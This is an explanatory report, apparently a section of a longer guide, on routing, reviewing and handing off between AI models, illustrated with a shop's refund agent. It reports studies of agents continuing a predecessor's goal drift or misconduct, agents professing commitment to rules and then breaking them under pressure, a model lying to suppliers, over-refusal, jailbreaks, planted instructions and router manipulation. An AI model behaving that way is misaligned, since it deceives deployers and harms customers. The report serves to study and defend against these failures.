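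A shop's errors are rarer than that, so correlation matters more. The shop's models A and B have bad-refund rates of 2% and 5%. B would approve about 60% of A's bad refunds if the correlation were 0.36 and about 45% if it were 0.26, compared with 5% if their errors were independent. Replacing B with a reviewer that errs on 3% of requests, with the correlation still at 0.36, would help the shop about as much as lowering the correlation to 0.26.

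A weak reviewing model from another provider can be worse than a strong one from the same provider. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 checked their own and one another's mathematical proofs. Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest checker, marked almost everything correct, whichever model had written it. GPT-5 was better at finding errors in its own proofs than in Gemini's.

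Adding more reviewers brings little if they err alike. Hossain and colleagues use a standard formula for how many independent reviewers a group is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where n is the number of reviewers and r is the average correlation of their errors. At the correlation of 0.56 between GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, three reviewers are worth about 1.4. On the safety dataset, where the correlation was 0.60, a majority vote among the three was right 68% of the time, less than the 71% that they averaged individually. Adding five small open models to six large ones doubled the effective number on the general pairs from 1.9 to 3.8, but raised the vote's accuracy only from 90% to 91.5%, because the small models made more mistakes of their own.

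Gorbett and colleagues suggest a check that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The shop can ask each model, in separate requests, whether a refund fits the policy and whether it breaks the policy. A model that answers yes to both must be wrong on one of them, and if both models answer yes to both questions about the same refund, they share an error. In the tests, this caught between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted in their written verdicts. The check misses the error when a model gets both answers wrong, for example because a customer's story has completely misled it.

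To catch those errors, the shop needs cases that people have already judged. It can mix refunds that A should not have paid with genuine ones and ask B to review them all. The share of A's bad refunds that B approves is the overlap that matters to the shop, whatever its cause. The shop can then repeat the test without the customers' messages, showing B only the order record, the photograph and the policy. If B rejects many more of the bad refunds this time, the customers' pleading was influencing both models, and the shop can withhold the messages from B in future reviews.

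## What routing does to the rate of harmful answers

A router can give fewer harmful answers than any single model if it sends each request to the model least likely to answer it harmfully, as the earlier arithmetic showed. Few routers try to do this, and most choose models by quality and price, so they change the rate of harmful answers without measuring it.

### How a router chooses

When a customer writes about a cracked kettle, the router converts the message into numbers that represent its words or its meaning. From those numbers it predicts how good each model's answer would be and how much it would cost. It gives each model a score, picks the highest and sends the message there. Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *MultiTurnRoute*, write the score as

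score = (1 − λ) × predicted quality − λ × predicted cost

The deployer sets λ, a number between 0 and 1, and a higher value gives more weight to cost. Suppose the router predicts a quality of 0.90 for model A and 0.85 for model B, with costs of 0.6 and 0.1 on a common scale. If λ is 0.05, the router picks A, which scores 0.83 to B's 0.80. If the deployer raises λ to 0.2, the router picks B, which scores 0.66 to A's 0.60.

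Routers base their predictions on past results. Some find earlier requests similar to the new one and check which model did best on those. Others use a small model, trained on many comparisons between models, to predict which will do best.

Early systems, such as the one in *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), used a cascade. A cheap model answers first, a scoring program rates the answer, and a more expensive model takes over only if the score is too low. FrugalGPT's cascade matched the best single model of the time at up to 98% lower cost. Unlike a router, which has to choose a model from the request alone, a cascade can check an answer before deciding whether to use another model.

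RouteLLM, a set of routers from 2024, was trained mainly on 80,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. It estimates the chance that a strong model's answer would win and uses that model only if the chance is high enough.

Routing reached a mass audience in August 2025 with GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that chooses between them based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needs and any explicit request to think hard. Fortune (2025) reported that many users thought GPT-5 was a single model. That December, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users on its free plan and its cheap Go plan to the reasoning model. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* presented this as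 a way to save money.

In late 2026 most routers still look only at the latest message, according to Xue and colleagues. Their router also uses the earlier conversation and accounts for the discount (90% in the Claude prices they cite) that providers give on text a model has already processed. With a discount that large, staying with an expensive model can cost less than moving to a cheap one. Some routers add safety checks. Bhatti and Vaddina mention vLLM Semantic Router, free software that looks for jailbreaks and personal data before passing a request to any model.

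### A harm rate that nobody chose

The scoring rule contains no term for harm. Suppose the shop's manager changes only the weight on cost, and the share of messages sent to B rises from one fifth to four fifths. If each model fails at its usual rate, bad refunds rise from 2.6% to 4.4% of messages. At 100,000 messages a month, that is 1,800 more bad refunds.

Predicted quality could reflect some of this harm if the people rating the answers gave bad refunds low scores, but a customer who has received an undeserved $40 will probably rate the answer highly. OpenAI trains its router partly on how often users prefer a response and when they switch models. If customers tend to switch away from a model that refuses them, a router trained on such signals could learn to send doubtful claims to the more lenient model. OpenAI also trains on measured correctness, which would counteract this, and there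 is no public evidence that its router behaves this way.

*How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin, 2025) tested where routers send harmful requests, using 50 harmful prompts in plain form and with two kinds of jailbreak. The RouteLLM routers chose between GPT-4o and the much smaller Mistral 7B. Two commercial routers from Amazon each chose between models from a single provider.

| Router | Harmful prompts sent to the stronger model |
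|---|---|
| RouteLLM, matrix factorisation | 4% |
| RouteLLM, small text classifier | 8% |
| RouteLLM, adapted Llama model | 48% |
| Random choice | 50% |
| Amazon, Anthropic's models | 10% |
| Amazon, Meta's models | 69% |

Mistral 7B complied with every harmful prompt, while GPT-4o refused all of the plain ones. The first router in the table would therefore give harmful answers to about 96% of plain harmful prompts, compared with 50% if a coin toss chose the model and none if GPT-4o answered them all.

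The routers seem to have learned which categories of request the stronger model tends to win. They sent nearly all arithmetic and programming to GPT-4o, however easy it was, and the first router sent most writing tasks to the weaker model. A harmful request may look like an easy writing task, and it is easy for a model without safeguards. The models in this test are old, and the gap in refusals between cheap and expensive models may be smaller in a newer pool, but the scoring rule would not measure that gap in either case.

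A router's mistakes can also reinforce themselves when its past decisions become its training data, as *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) describes. If the router has nearly always sent warranty disputes to B, it has few examples of A handling them, so it has little chance of learning that A handles them better.

### How far models differ

Recent tests find large differences in safety between models, so the choice of model matters. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 500 prompts about risks to children. Some prompts came from imagined children who were lonely or unwell, and others from people trying to deceive or exploit a child. The share of unacceptable answers ranged from 2.3% for Claude Fable 5 to 58.0% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 did much better than GPT-5.4, so upgrading within one provider also changed the rate.

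The models had different weak areas. GPT-5.4 failed often on requests whose answers would help someone harm a child, while Grok 4.1 was especially weak on emotional dependence and mental illness. All seven models failed on only three of the 500 prompts, so a perfect router could have cut the failure rate to about 0.6%. But choosing Fable 5 over GPT-5.4 already lowers the rate by 56 percentage points, and perfect routing would lower it by fewer than two more.

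Three AI judges marked the answers, and Claude Opus 4.6 had 70% of the weight, which might favour another Claude model. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues set the weights to match human ratings, and the judges agreed with parents about as well as parents agreed with one another. The test does not penalise needless refusals, so a program that refused everything would have scored almost perfectly.

Open models differ less on one recent test of agents. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports how four models handled 194 openly malicious tasks. K2-Horizon refused 58% outright, the lowest share, and GLM-5.2 refused 72%, the highest. When the malicious instruction was hidden in material the agent read while working, the models refused outright between 2.5% and 22.5% of 40 tasks. The safest model wrongly refused one of 57 harmless tasks, and the others refused none.

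Refusals are easy to count, so a deployer might be tempted to choose the model that refuses most. *RefusalBench* (2026) shows why this goes wrong. It tests models on questions from biological research, some dangerous and some not, and scores how well each model tells them apart with a statistic that amounts to

J = share of dangerous requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

A model scores zero if it refuses everything or answers everything. Kimi K2.6 refused the most of any model tested but scored close to zero. Grok 4.20 refused about half as often as Claude Opus 4.7 and scored higher. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), which tested four models in Chinese, also found that refusal rates did not explain which models gave the fewest unsafe answers.

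### Routers that aim for less harm

A router can choose models by predicted harm instead of predicted quality. Its deployer needs to know whether this gives fewer harmful answers than sending every request to one well-chosen model. Bhatti and Vaddina studied this with HELM Safety, a public collection of test results with 44 models' answers to the same 393 harmful requests in seven categories. They counted an answer as harmful if either of two AI judges marked it as harmful.

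Each model has a small predictor, trained to estimate from the words of a request how likely that model is to answer harmfully. The router sends the request to the model with the lowest estimate. A setting controls how much the estimates depend on the individual request rather than on the model's average across requests. If they depend only on the average, the router always uses the same model.

Whether a router appears to reduce harmful answers depends on how the researcher picks the fixed model to compare it with. Suppose ten models all have a true harm rate of 10%, and a researcher tests each on 50 requests. By luck alone, the best of the ten will show a rate of about 4%. A router with a true rate of 8% will look worse than that model, although it would give harmful answers less often than any of the ten in use. A deployer has to pick a model before seeing next month's requests, so in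 a fair test the researcher also has to pick the fixed model before seeing the test results.

Bhatti and Vaddina therefore divided the seven categories into five groups. They used four groups to choose the fixed model and train the router, tested both on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had been used for testing. This simulates a deployer receiving kinds of requests that its own tests didn't cover. For small pools, they averaged the results across 200 random selections of models.

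| Models available | Fixed model chosen in advance | Router | Fixed model chosen with hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.0% | 22.3% | 18.7% |
| 3 | 19.5% | 18.1% | 12.8% |
| 5 | 16.2% | 13.9% | 6.5% |
| 44 | 11.3% | 8.2% | 0% |

The last column shows the "false floor" of the paper's title. With 44 models to choose from, at least one gave no harmful answers in each test group, but it was not the same model every time. Over all 393 requests, even the safest model had a harm rate of 3.3%. At every pool size, the router had a higher harm rate than the best model picked in hindsight, but on average its rate was slightly lower than that of a model a deployer could have picked without hindsight.

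Picking a model at random gives a harm rate of about 33%. Choosing the better of two models based on past data lowers that to 23.0%, and choosing the best of all 44 lowers it to 11.3%. The router lowers the rate by another 0.7 percentage points with two models and 3.1 with 44. Most of the reduction therefore came from testing the models and having more to choose from, and little came from the router.

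Almost none of the router's small gain came from switching between requests. With two models available, it sent every test request to the same model as the fixed choice in 91% of cases. In nearly all the other cases, it sent every request to the other model. With three or more models, the tuned router never used more than one model within a test group. In effect, it picked a fixed model based on predicted harm instead of harm already observed.

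This suggests that the shop would do better to spend its next month testing three more candidates than building a router between the two it has. That is only true if testing a candidate takes little work. Bhatti and Vaddina already had results for all 44 models, but the shop would have to adapt its instructions and filters to each model before testing it would be informative.

Choosing a model only for low harm can also lead to more refusals of harmless requests. The least harmful of the 44 models refused such requests at 1.62 times the median rate, and 36 of the others refused fewer. If a typical model wrongly rejects 5% of genuine refund claims, a model with 1.62 times that rate would reject about 8%. Out of 10,000 customers with a cracked kettle, 310 more would be wrongly denied a refund.

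Some of these numbers depend heavily on the choice of judge and test. The gain of 3.1 points with 44 models comes from counting an answer as harmful when either judge flags it. The gain falls to 1.0 point with the Llama judge alone and disappears with the GPT judge alone. With two models, it stays between 0.6 and 0.9 points regardless of the judge. A quarter of the requests concern copyright, which most deployers would not consider the most serious kind of harm, and these requests account for much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar categories. The loss from choosing without hindsight was also much smaller on most of the other safety tests that Bhatti and Vaddina examined.

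The requests were single messages, mostly in English. For agents, Bhatti and Vaddina used AgentDojo, a test in which agents carry out tasks and meet malicious instructions planted in the data they read. Even a perfect router would have cut harm there by no more than about two points. One reason is that the best model's rate was already close to zero. The other, which would apply to any agent, is that the router chooses a model when the customer's message arrives. It can't detect a planted instruction from that message if the instruction is in an attachment that the agent may open five steps later.

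### When outsiders influence the choice

A router that reads customers' messages gives customers some influence over which model answers. Some may use it to get an expensive model's answer at a cheap model's price, and others to reach the model with the weakest safeguards. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RerouteGuard*, tested four routers and found that specially written text could change which model the routers chose, most reliably towards the more expensive one.

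They also built a detector that screens messages before the router sees them. It caught over 99% of the known kinds of manipulation and wrongly flagged fewer than 2.5% of ordinary requests on average. But manipulation is probably rare. Suppose 100 of the shop's 100,000 monthly messages are attempts. The detector catches 99 of them and, at a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, also flags about 2,500 harmless messages, so about 96% of the flagged messages are harmless. The shop would do better to send flagged messages to its strictest model than to block them, because innocent customers would still get an answer and manipulators would gain nothing. New methods of manipulation may also get past a detector trained on the old ones.

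*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* recommends choosing the model without using the customer's words. The application can instead route by whether the conversation began on the refund page, how much the order was worth and what kind of account the customer has. If the shop sends every conversation that could lead to a payment to model A, the customer can't get the conversation moved to model B by rephrasing a request. The customer can still try to talk A into a bad refund, but the shop then has only one model to defend on that route.

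The harm an attacker can cause by manipulating a router depends on the least safe model the router can choose. Bhatti and Vaddina calculated this for systems that send risky-looking requests to a safer model and all others to a cheap one. With Command R+ as the cheap model, the harm rate on AgentDojo was 0.3%, but it would rise to 5.9% if an attacker could force every request onto Command R+. With another cheap model, which Meta had trained to resist planted instructions, the rate stayed at zero. A deployer should therefore test every model in the pool as though it might have to answer the most dangerous requests, even if the router is supposed to send those elsewhere.

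### The best case for routing on safety

The same Command R+ figures show routing at its most useful. Passing risky requests to a safer model removed almost all of the harm Command R+ would have done alone. It also raised the share of tasks completed from 30% to 71%, so the system must have sent much of the work to the safer model. This was the only one of the 13 cheap combinations with acceptable levels of both harm and usefulness in which routing made the system safer. In the other 12, the cheap model was already safe.

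Routing also does well when new requests resemble old ones. When Bhatti and Vaddina divided the 393 requests at random, so that every category appeared in both training and testing, the router beat even the fixed model chosen with hindsight, by 1.5 to 3.6 points depending on the size of the pool. The router could now identify a request's category and use training data on which models handled that category badly. Given one request that a model answers harmfully and one that it doesn't, the predictors rated the first as riskier 86% of the time, compared with 65% for unfamiliar categories.

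A shop that sells kettles may be closer to the familiar case than a general chatbot is, because most of its messages will keep being about damage, late delivery and returns. If A is good at judging photographs and B at reading delivery records, a router can learn a lasting rule for choosing between them. The exception is a new kind of fraudulent claim, which is where the shop most needs protection.

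Routing can also limit how many harmless requests a strict model turns away, a benefit that harm rates alone don't measure. Suppose the shop's ordinary model pays bad refunds on 5% of messages and wrongly turns away 5% of harmless requests, while a strict model pays bad refunds on 2% and turns away 8%. A router flags a tenth of messages as risky, and these account for four fifths of the ordinary model's bad refunds. The results below assume that the strict model prevents the same proportion of bad refunds among flagged and unflagged messages.

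| Who answers | Bad refunds | Harmless requests turned away |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model only | 5% | 5% |
| Strict model only | 2% | 8% |
| Strict model for the flagged tenth | 2.6% | about 5.3% |

The router achieves 80% of the strict model's reduction in bad refunds, with about a tenth of the extra refusals. This result depends on how accurately the router flags risky messages. If the tenth of messages it flags contained only a tenth of the bad refunds, routing would do no better than sending a random tenth to the strict model.

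Providers already use this design among their own models. In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a system that can move a ChatGPT conversation on a sensitive or emotional topic to a model that handles such topics more carefully. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the system chooses a model for each message and that ChatGPT will tell users which model is active if they ask. Anthropic sends some cybersecurity and biology requests to weaker models, as described earlier. A safety-aware router needs to identify the kind of harm at stake as well as estimate its likelihood, because a distressed user needs a more careful answer and a would-be attacker should get a less capable one.

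The shop can test at little expense whether its router has learned anything general. It trains the router on all of last year's messages except claims about recalled products, then tests it on those claims. For comparison, it picks a single model using the same training messages. If the router approves fewer bad refunds on the recall claims than that model does, without rejecting more genuine claims, it may also cope with a kind of claim nobody has anticipated. If the router does better only when its training included recalls, the shop can use it for familiar claims and send unusual ones to the model with the best overall record.

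## What changes when one model takes over from another

A router that chooses a model for each message will often hand a conversation from one model to another, and failover does the same if the first model fails mid-chat. At this handoff, the second model receives the whole conversation as input, including replies it didn't write. The shop may know how often model B pays bad refunds in conversations that B handles from the start, but that rate may not hold for conversations that model A began. Similarly, a shop that migrates its agent to a new model usually keeps the old instructions and stored customer notes and expects the agent to behave as before, but it may not.

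### Handoffs within a conversation

Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, measured handoffs among nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. One model wrote every reply except the last, and a second model wrote the last. With each model tried in both roles, this gives a nine-by-nine grid, in which 72 combinations involve a change of model. Khraishi and colleagues ran every combination on 200 conversations from each of two benchmarks and defined

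effect of a handoff from A to B = B's score after A's replies − B's score after its own replies

Multi-IF, one of the benchmarks, tests instruction-following over three user messages. Each message adds requirements that software can check, such as a length limit or a required keyword, and the conversation passes only if it meets all of them by the end. Handoffs changed the pass rate by between −8 and +13 percentage points. In the other benchmark, CoQA, the model answers ten questions about a passage, and handoffs changed the score for the last answer by at most about 4 points in either direction.

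One pair of models on Multi-IF shows how much the direction matters.

| Model that wrote the first two replies | Model that wrote the last reply | Conversations that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.9% |
| GPT-5-nano | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.4% |
| GPT-5-nano | GPT-5-nano | 33.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5-nano | 42.9% |

Haiku's score fell by about 7.5 points when it took over from GPT-5-nano. GPT-5-nano's score rose by 9.6 points when it took over from Haiku, matching Haiku's score when it worked alone. The score partly reflects how well the first model met the early requirements, so Haiku's final reply does not account for the whole drop.

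On CoQA, 22% of handoffs had a statistically significant effect at the 95% level, and 25% did on Multi-IF. If handoffs had no effect, about 5% would appear significant by chance. Nine of the 16 significant effects on CoQA were improvements, as were 16 of the 18 on Multi-IF. Thirteen of the 16 improvements on Multi-IF were for GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored poorly on their own and did better after another model had started well.

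Khraishi and colleagues split each effect into parts:

effect ≈ overall average + A's influence as first model + B's susceptibility as second model

This formula accounts for 70% of the variation on CoQA and 74% on Multi-IF. For GPT-5-nano followed by Haiku, it predicts a loss of 4.6 points, so the remaining 3 points are specific to that pair. A deployer with nine models could therefore track 18 numbers, two per model, instead of testing all 72 handoffs, and then test the riskiest pairs directly. But these numbers depend on the task. A model's influence on its successors correlated moderately across the two benchmarks (0.6), but its susceptibility to other models' text correlated only weakly (0.2).

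The CoQA passage stayed in the conversation, so the second model could always have looked up the answer. Khraishi and colleagues think the second model sometimes assumes earlier replies are correct instead of rereading the passage. If model A wrongly tells a customer that a kettle has a three-year warranty, model B may accept this even though the conversation includes the actual terms.

Word limits and reading questions have little to do with alignment, so these scores don't show whether a handoff makes a model more willing to do harm. But a second model that defers to an earlier mistake about a warranty might also defer to an earlier decision to ignore the refund policy.

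### Habits that pass between models

In longer tasks, the second model can also pick up the first one's way of working. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave agents series of linked tasks, such as purchases that had to fit earlier ones and a remaining budget. When working from its own history, the open model Qwen3.5-27B wrote about the budget and about verifying its choices more often than the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B did. After taking over the smaller model's history, it did both almost as rarely as the smaller model. The smaller model also picked up the larger one's habits when it took over the larger one's history.

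Stronger models generally did worse after taking over from weaker ones, and weaker models did better after taking over from stronger ones. The pattern held when Choi and colleagues compared only runs whose histories had the same successes and failures, so inherited mistakes can't be the whole explanation. Failing to check the order record is ordinary carelessness, but it makes an agent easier for a fraudster to fool.

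A deployer can choose how much of the first model's history to pass to the second. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of this choice in 58,000 runs of coding agents, using a cheap and an expensive model from Anthropic and another such pair from OpenAI. One model began a programming task and the other finished it. The second model always received the edited files, but only sometimes the record of how the first had worked. The table shows how much of the gap in success rate between the cheap and expensive models the combination closed.

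| Handoff | With the full record | With the edited files only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, cheap to expensive | 47% | 64% |
| GPT, cheap to expensive | 36% | 84% |
| Claude, expensive to cheap | 50% | 28% |
| GPT, expensive to cheap | 79% | 53% |

The expensive model did worse when given the cheap model's record, while the cheap model benefited from the expensive one's. Choi and colleagues found the same pattern when they replaced the full history with a summary: stronger successors did better and weaker ones did worse.

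If harmful habits spread the same way, a shop that hands a conversation from a lax model to a strict one should pass on the customer's messages, the order record and any promises made, but leave out the first model's reasoning. That is a guess, because both experiments measured success at tasks rather than harmful behavior. The more capable model is not always better behaved, as GPT-6 Sol's lies to suppliers showed, so the shop would have to measure which of its models is stricter.

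### Taking over from a model that has gone wrong

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, came closer to testing alignment. They put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund, with instructions to maximise profit, and sent them messages urging them to favour companies with low emissions instead. They measured how far an agent had moved from its instructions as

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in profitable stocks − money in low-emission stocks) ÷ total budget

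Menon and colleagues measured how far AI agents investing in stocks drifted from their goal. An agent with 70% of its budget in the profitable stocks and 30% in the others has a drift of 0.3. Over 30 steps, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted, while seven newer models or model versions showed almost no drift. The researchers then had the newer models continue one of GPT-4o-mini's drifting runs for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash moved further from the goal, although they had resisted the same pressure on their own. Versions that reason at length before acting resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the goal.

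The result depended on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, most models recovered after taking over from GPT-4o-mini. The models were told to put insured patients first, and "drift" meant putting the sickest first. Many people would approve of that, so these scores measure obedience to the deployer rather than alignment in the wider sense.

A model's own history can also keep it on an old goal. When Menon and colleagues changed the goal partway through a run without changing the model, Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. This suggests that the history itself is the danger, whichever model wrote it. But handing a drifting run to GPT-5.1 was still far better than leaving it with GPT-4o-mini. So if model A starts paying out too easily, the shop should still move its customers to model B, but B may do worse in A's open conversations than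 its test results suggest. The shop can reduce this risk by having B restart those conversations from the order records.

*History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) tests models on plainly harmful choices. In each of its 100 scenarios, an agent has already taken three harmful decisions and must now choose among two safe and two harmful next steps. In one, a student has bought a leaked exam paper and studied from it. Under neutral instructions, six of the 17 models tested, all six from Anthropic or OpenAI, never picked a harmful step, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did so 76% of the time. Rearranging the options lowered Gemini's rate to 47%, so their order explained part of it. A person wrote these histories, and they are more blatant than most of what a customer-service model would leave behind. Still, the results suggest that some models would stop a predecessor's misconduct and others would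 continue it.

*Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (2026) includes a small test of refusals. A tiny model on the user's device begins each answer so that text appears immediately, and a large model on a remote server continues it. Given 80 requests that a model should not answer directly, the tiny model refused 31. The large model steered 33 of the other 49 to a harmless answer. The remaining 16, a fifth of all the requests, were neither refused by the tiny model nor steered to a harmless answer. Without results for the large model answering alone, nobody can tell whether the tiny model's opening words made the large model less likely to refuse.

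No one appears to have published a grid like Khraishi and colleagues' for refusals or harmful actions, so a deployer who wants to know whether handoffs between two providers' models raise the harm rate has to test it. Khraishi and colleagues suggest replaying past conversations up to a handoff and letting the candidate model continue them. The shop could replay conversations in which A had begun to give in to a customer, and compare B's bad-refund rate after the handoff with its rate when it handles the same customers from the start.

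### A new model under the same instructions

When an agent migrates to a new model, it keeps its instructions and memory, even if no conversation carries over. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether these are enough to keep the agent's behaviour the same. They wrote a persona for a workplace assistant that treats rules as non-negotiable, and memories of three occasions when it had resisted pressure to cut corners. They gave both to three open models: GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma4-31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

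Each of the 5,760 runs had three stages. The agent first explained how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. It then made a decision in one of 12 regulated domains, choosing from a list in which only some options followed the rules. Finally, someone challenged its choice. Depending on the scenario, the pressure came from a deadline, a manager or an argument that the rule did not apply. Another model judged whether the final choice followed the rules.

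| Model | Runs in which it professed strong commitment | Runs in which it complied under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 100% | 97.1% |
| DeepSeek | 100% | 94.5% |
| GLM | 100% | 93.8% |

Gemma's violation rate differed significantly from GLM's, by 3.3 percentage points, and from DeepSeek's, by 2.5. GLM and DeepSeek differed by only 0.7 points, which chance could explain. The 3.3-point difference is large relative to Gemma's low rate. In 1,000 decisions like these, GLM would break the rules about 62 times and Gemma about 29, so replacing Gemma with GLM would roughly double the number of violations.

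Kang and colleagues gave three models the same text and use "drift" to mean the difference in compliance rates between two of them, not a change in one agent over time. Reversing a harmful replacement therefore improves compliance by the same amount, as when moving from GLM to Gemma improves it by 3.3 points. The evidence for the 2.5-point difference is weak. Its 95% confidence interval starts at 0.1, Kang and colleagues did not correct for testing several pairs, and the runs were variations on just 12 basic scenarios.

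Every model expressed strong commitment in every run, including the runs in which it later broke the rules, so the agents' promises did not predict their behavior. To find out whether a new model will follow its refund policy, a shop has to put the model under pressure and watch what it does, because asking the model will reveal nothing.

Telling the agent about the change did not help either. In some runs, the instructions included a note that the agent's "backend infrastructure was recently updated", that its values remained the same, and that it should return to them if it noticed any change in its behaviour. Compliance rose by 1.5 points for GLM and fell by 0.6 for DeepSeek and 1.4 for Gemma, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

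The persona and memories raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points but made no clear difference to the other two models. Without them, Gemma would have complied least of the three instead of most. A published ranking of models is therefore a poor guide for a deployer whose own instructions might reverse it.

This experiment is closely related to alignment because each agent had the rules, said it would follow them, and sometimes broke them when someone pressured it. The shop's agent faces the same situation with an insistent customer. But the agents chose from multiple-choice options, and Kang and colleagues tested no closed models, which may follow instructions differently. They also wrote the agents' memories in advance, whereas a real agent would have notes its old model had written over time.

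### Memory written by another model

Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, studied what happens to such notes. They created 48 artificial histories, had two small open models store each one, and asked both models 160 questions about each history. In one format, the model wrote notes in its own words, and in another it filled in fixed records, each with a subject, a relation and a value. For the shop, a note might read "customer unhappy about kettle, sorted out", while a record might read "order 1182, refund status, paid".

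| Format | Model reading the memory | Accuracy with its own memory | Accuracy with the other model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form notes | Llama | 37.6% | 47.5% |
| Free-form notes | Qwen | 47.2% | 33.9% |
| Fixed records | Llama | 84.6% | 84.5% |
| Fixed records | Qwen | 98.8% | 98.8% |

Llama gained 9.9 points when it used Qwen's free-form notes, and Qwen lost 13.3 points when it used Llama's, mainly because Llama wrote worse notes. In a preliminary check, Llama's notes kept 64.5% of the evidence needed to answer the questions, compared with 85.6% for Qwen's. Goyal and Ray attribute about 80% of the errors with notes to facts that the model that wrote them had lost or damaged, which no later model can recover.

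The fixed records lost almost nothing when they moved between models, but Goyal and Ray had designed them for the kinds of events in their histories. A shop could design similar records for orders, payments and promises, but it would still need free text for anything it hadn't foreseen.

The wording of notes may matter as well as their content. In *Rosetta Memory* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), models gave different answers when they read similar notes that were worded differently. Goyal and Ray rewrote notes in the new model's style, but this recovered no accuracy, though they call that test incomplete.

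Having the original conversations makes it possible to repair the notes. When Goyal and Ray tried to improve the notes using only the notes, they never got the new model back to 90% of its normal accuracy. With the original conversations, Qwen reached that level in 34 of 48 cases, but Llama always ran out of space before it finished. Keeping every conversation in case of a future migration also creates a privacy risk for customers.

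Losing a fact in the handover between models is more serious when the fact is a restriction. If the old model's notes leave out that a customer has already had two refunds, or has asked the shop not to write to an address she shares with a former partner, the new model may do harm even while following its instructions. A deployer can keep such restrictions in fixed records and have software enforce the most important ones, so that they don't depend on either model's notes.

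### People who rely on steady treatment

Even if two models have the same harm rate, switching between them can lead to inconsistent treatment. Suppose two customers report that the same kind of kettle cracked after fourteen months. Model A grants such claims 90% of the time and model B 20%. If A handles both claims, the customers get different answers 18% of the time, and if B handles both, 32%. If a router picks a model at random for each claim, they get different answers about half the time. Neither answer is necessarily harmful by itself, but a customer whose claim is refused has reason to feel cheated if a neighbour's was granted, and others learn that asking again can get a refused claim granted.

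Inconsistency within one conversation can do more damage. If A promises a customer a refund, the customer may throw the kettle away, only for B to refuse the refund because there is nothing to return. B will often keep A's promise because models tend to go along with earlier replies, but this tendency also leads B to keep promises that A should never have made. The shop can avoid some of these conflicts by assigning each customer to one model for the length of a claim. It then has to check that customers assigned to B don't always get the worse deal.

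The best evidence of how people react when one model replaces another comes from a change within one provider, OpenAI, which made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT in place of GPT-4o in August 2025. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), users described GPT-4o as a companion and a substitute for a therapist, and called its successors "cold" and "robotic". They reacted so strongly that OpenAI temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had "cried all morning".

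*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyses 1,482 posts from the backlash to GPT-4o's removal. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, such as friendship or companionship. Other posters had spent a long time learning its quirks and building their work around its answers, and lost much of that effort. Many also objected that they had been given no choice. People who post in a protest are not typical users, so these figures don't show how many users the change upset.

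Users are more likely to grieve for a replaced model if they used it for companionship, tutoring or emotional support than if they used it to shop. People who use these more personal services may have told the old model things they have told nobody else. If failover sends their next message to a model with a different manner, the reply may feel like a rejection when they need help. A router that picks a model for each message can repeat that experience many times in one evening.

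Valuing continuity can protect a model that should be withdrawn. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. The users who most miss an agreeable model may include those it flattered into bad decisions. In a planned migration, a deployer can announce the change and keep the old model available for a few weeks. When a deployer withdraws a model for doing harm, it can still explain why, but it can't keep the model available.

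## The safety work that each provider requires again

Some of the safety tuning a company has done for model A works with any model. The rest depends on how A responds, so the company has to repeat that work when it adds model B.

| Part of the safety tuning | What the shop can keep | What it must redo for model B |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The refund policy and definitions of damage | The wording and examples that make B follow them |
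| Further training | The training examples | The training itself |
| Refusal thresholds | The decision about which requests to refuse | The adjustments that make B refuse those requests and no others |
| Tool permissions | Limits that ordinary software enforces | The judgement about which actions B may take without approval |
| Filters | Fixed rules, such as a cap on payments | Filters that look for A's typical wording or errors |
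| Tests | The cases and the marking rules | Every run, plus new cases for B's own weaknesses |
| Monitoring | The logs and the staff who read them | The normal levels against which the shop sets its alarms |

### What carries over

Fine-tuning, in which a deployer trains a model further on its own examples, adjusts that model's numerical settings. Another provider's model has different settings, so the adjustments can't be copied to it. The shop can train B on the same examples, if B's provider allows it, but it then has to test the result from the beginning. It may also have to change the examples, because a set chosen to make a lenient model stricter could lead a strict model to refuse genuine claims.

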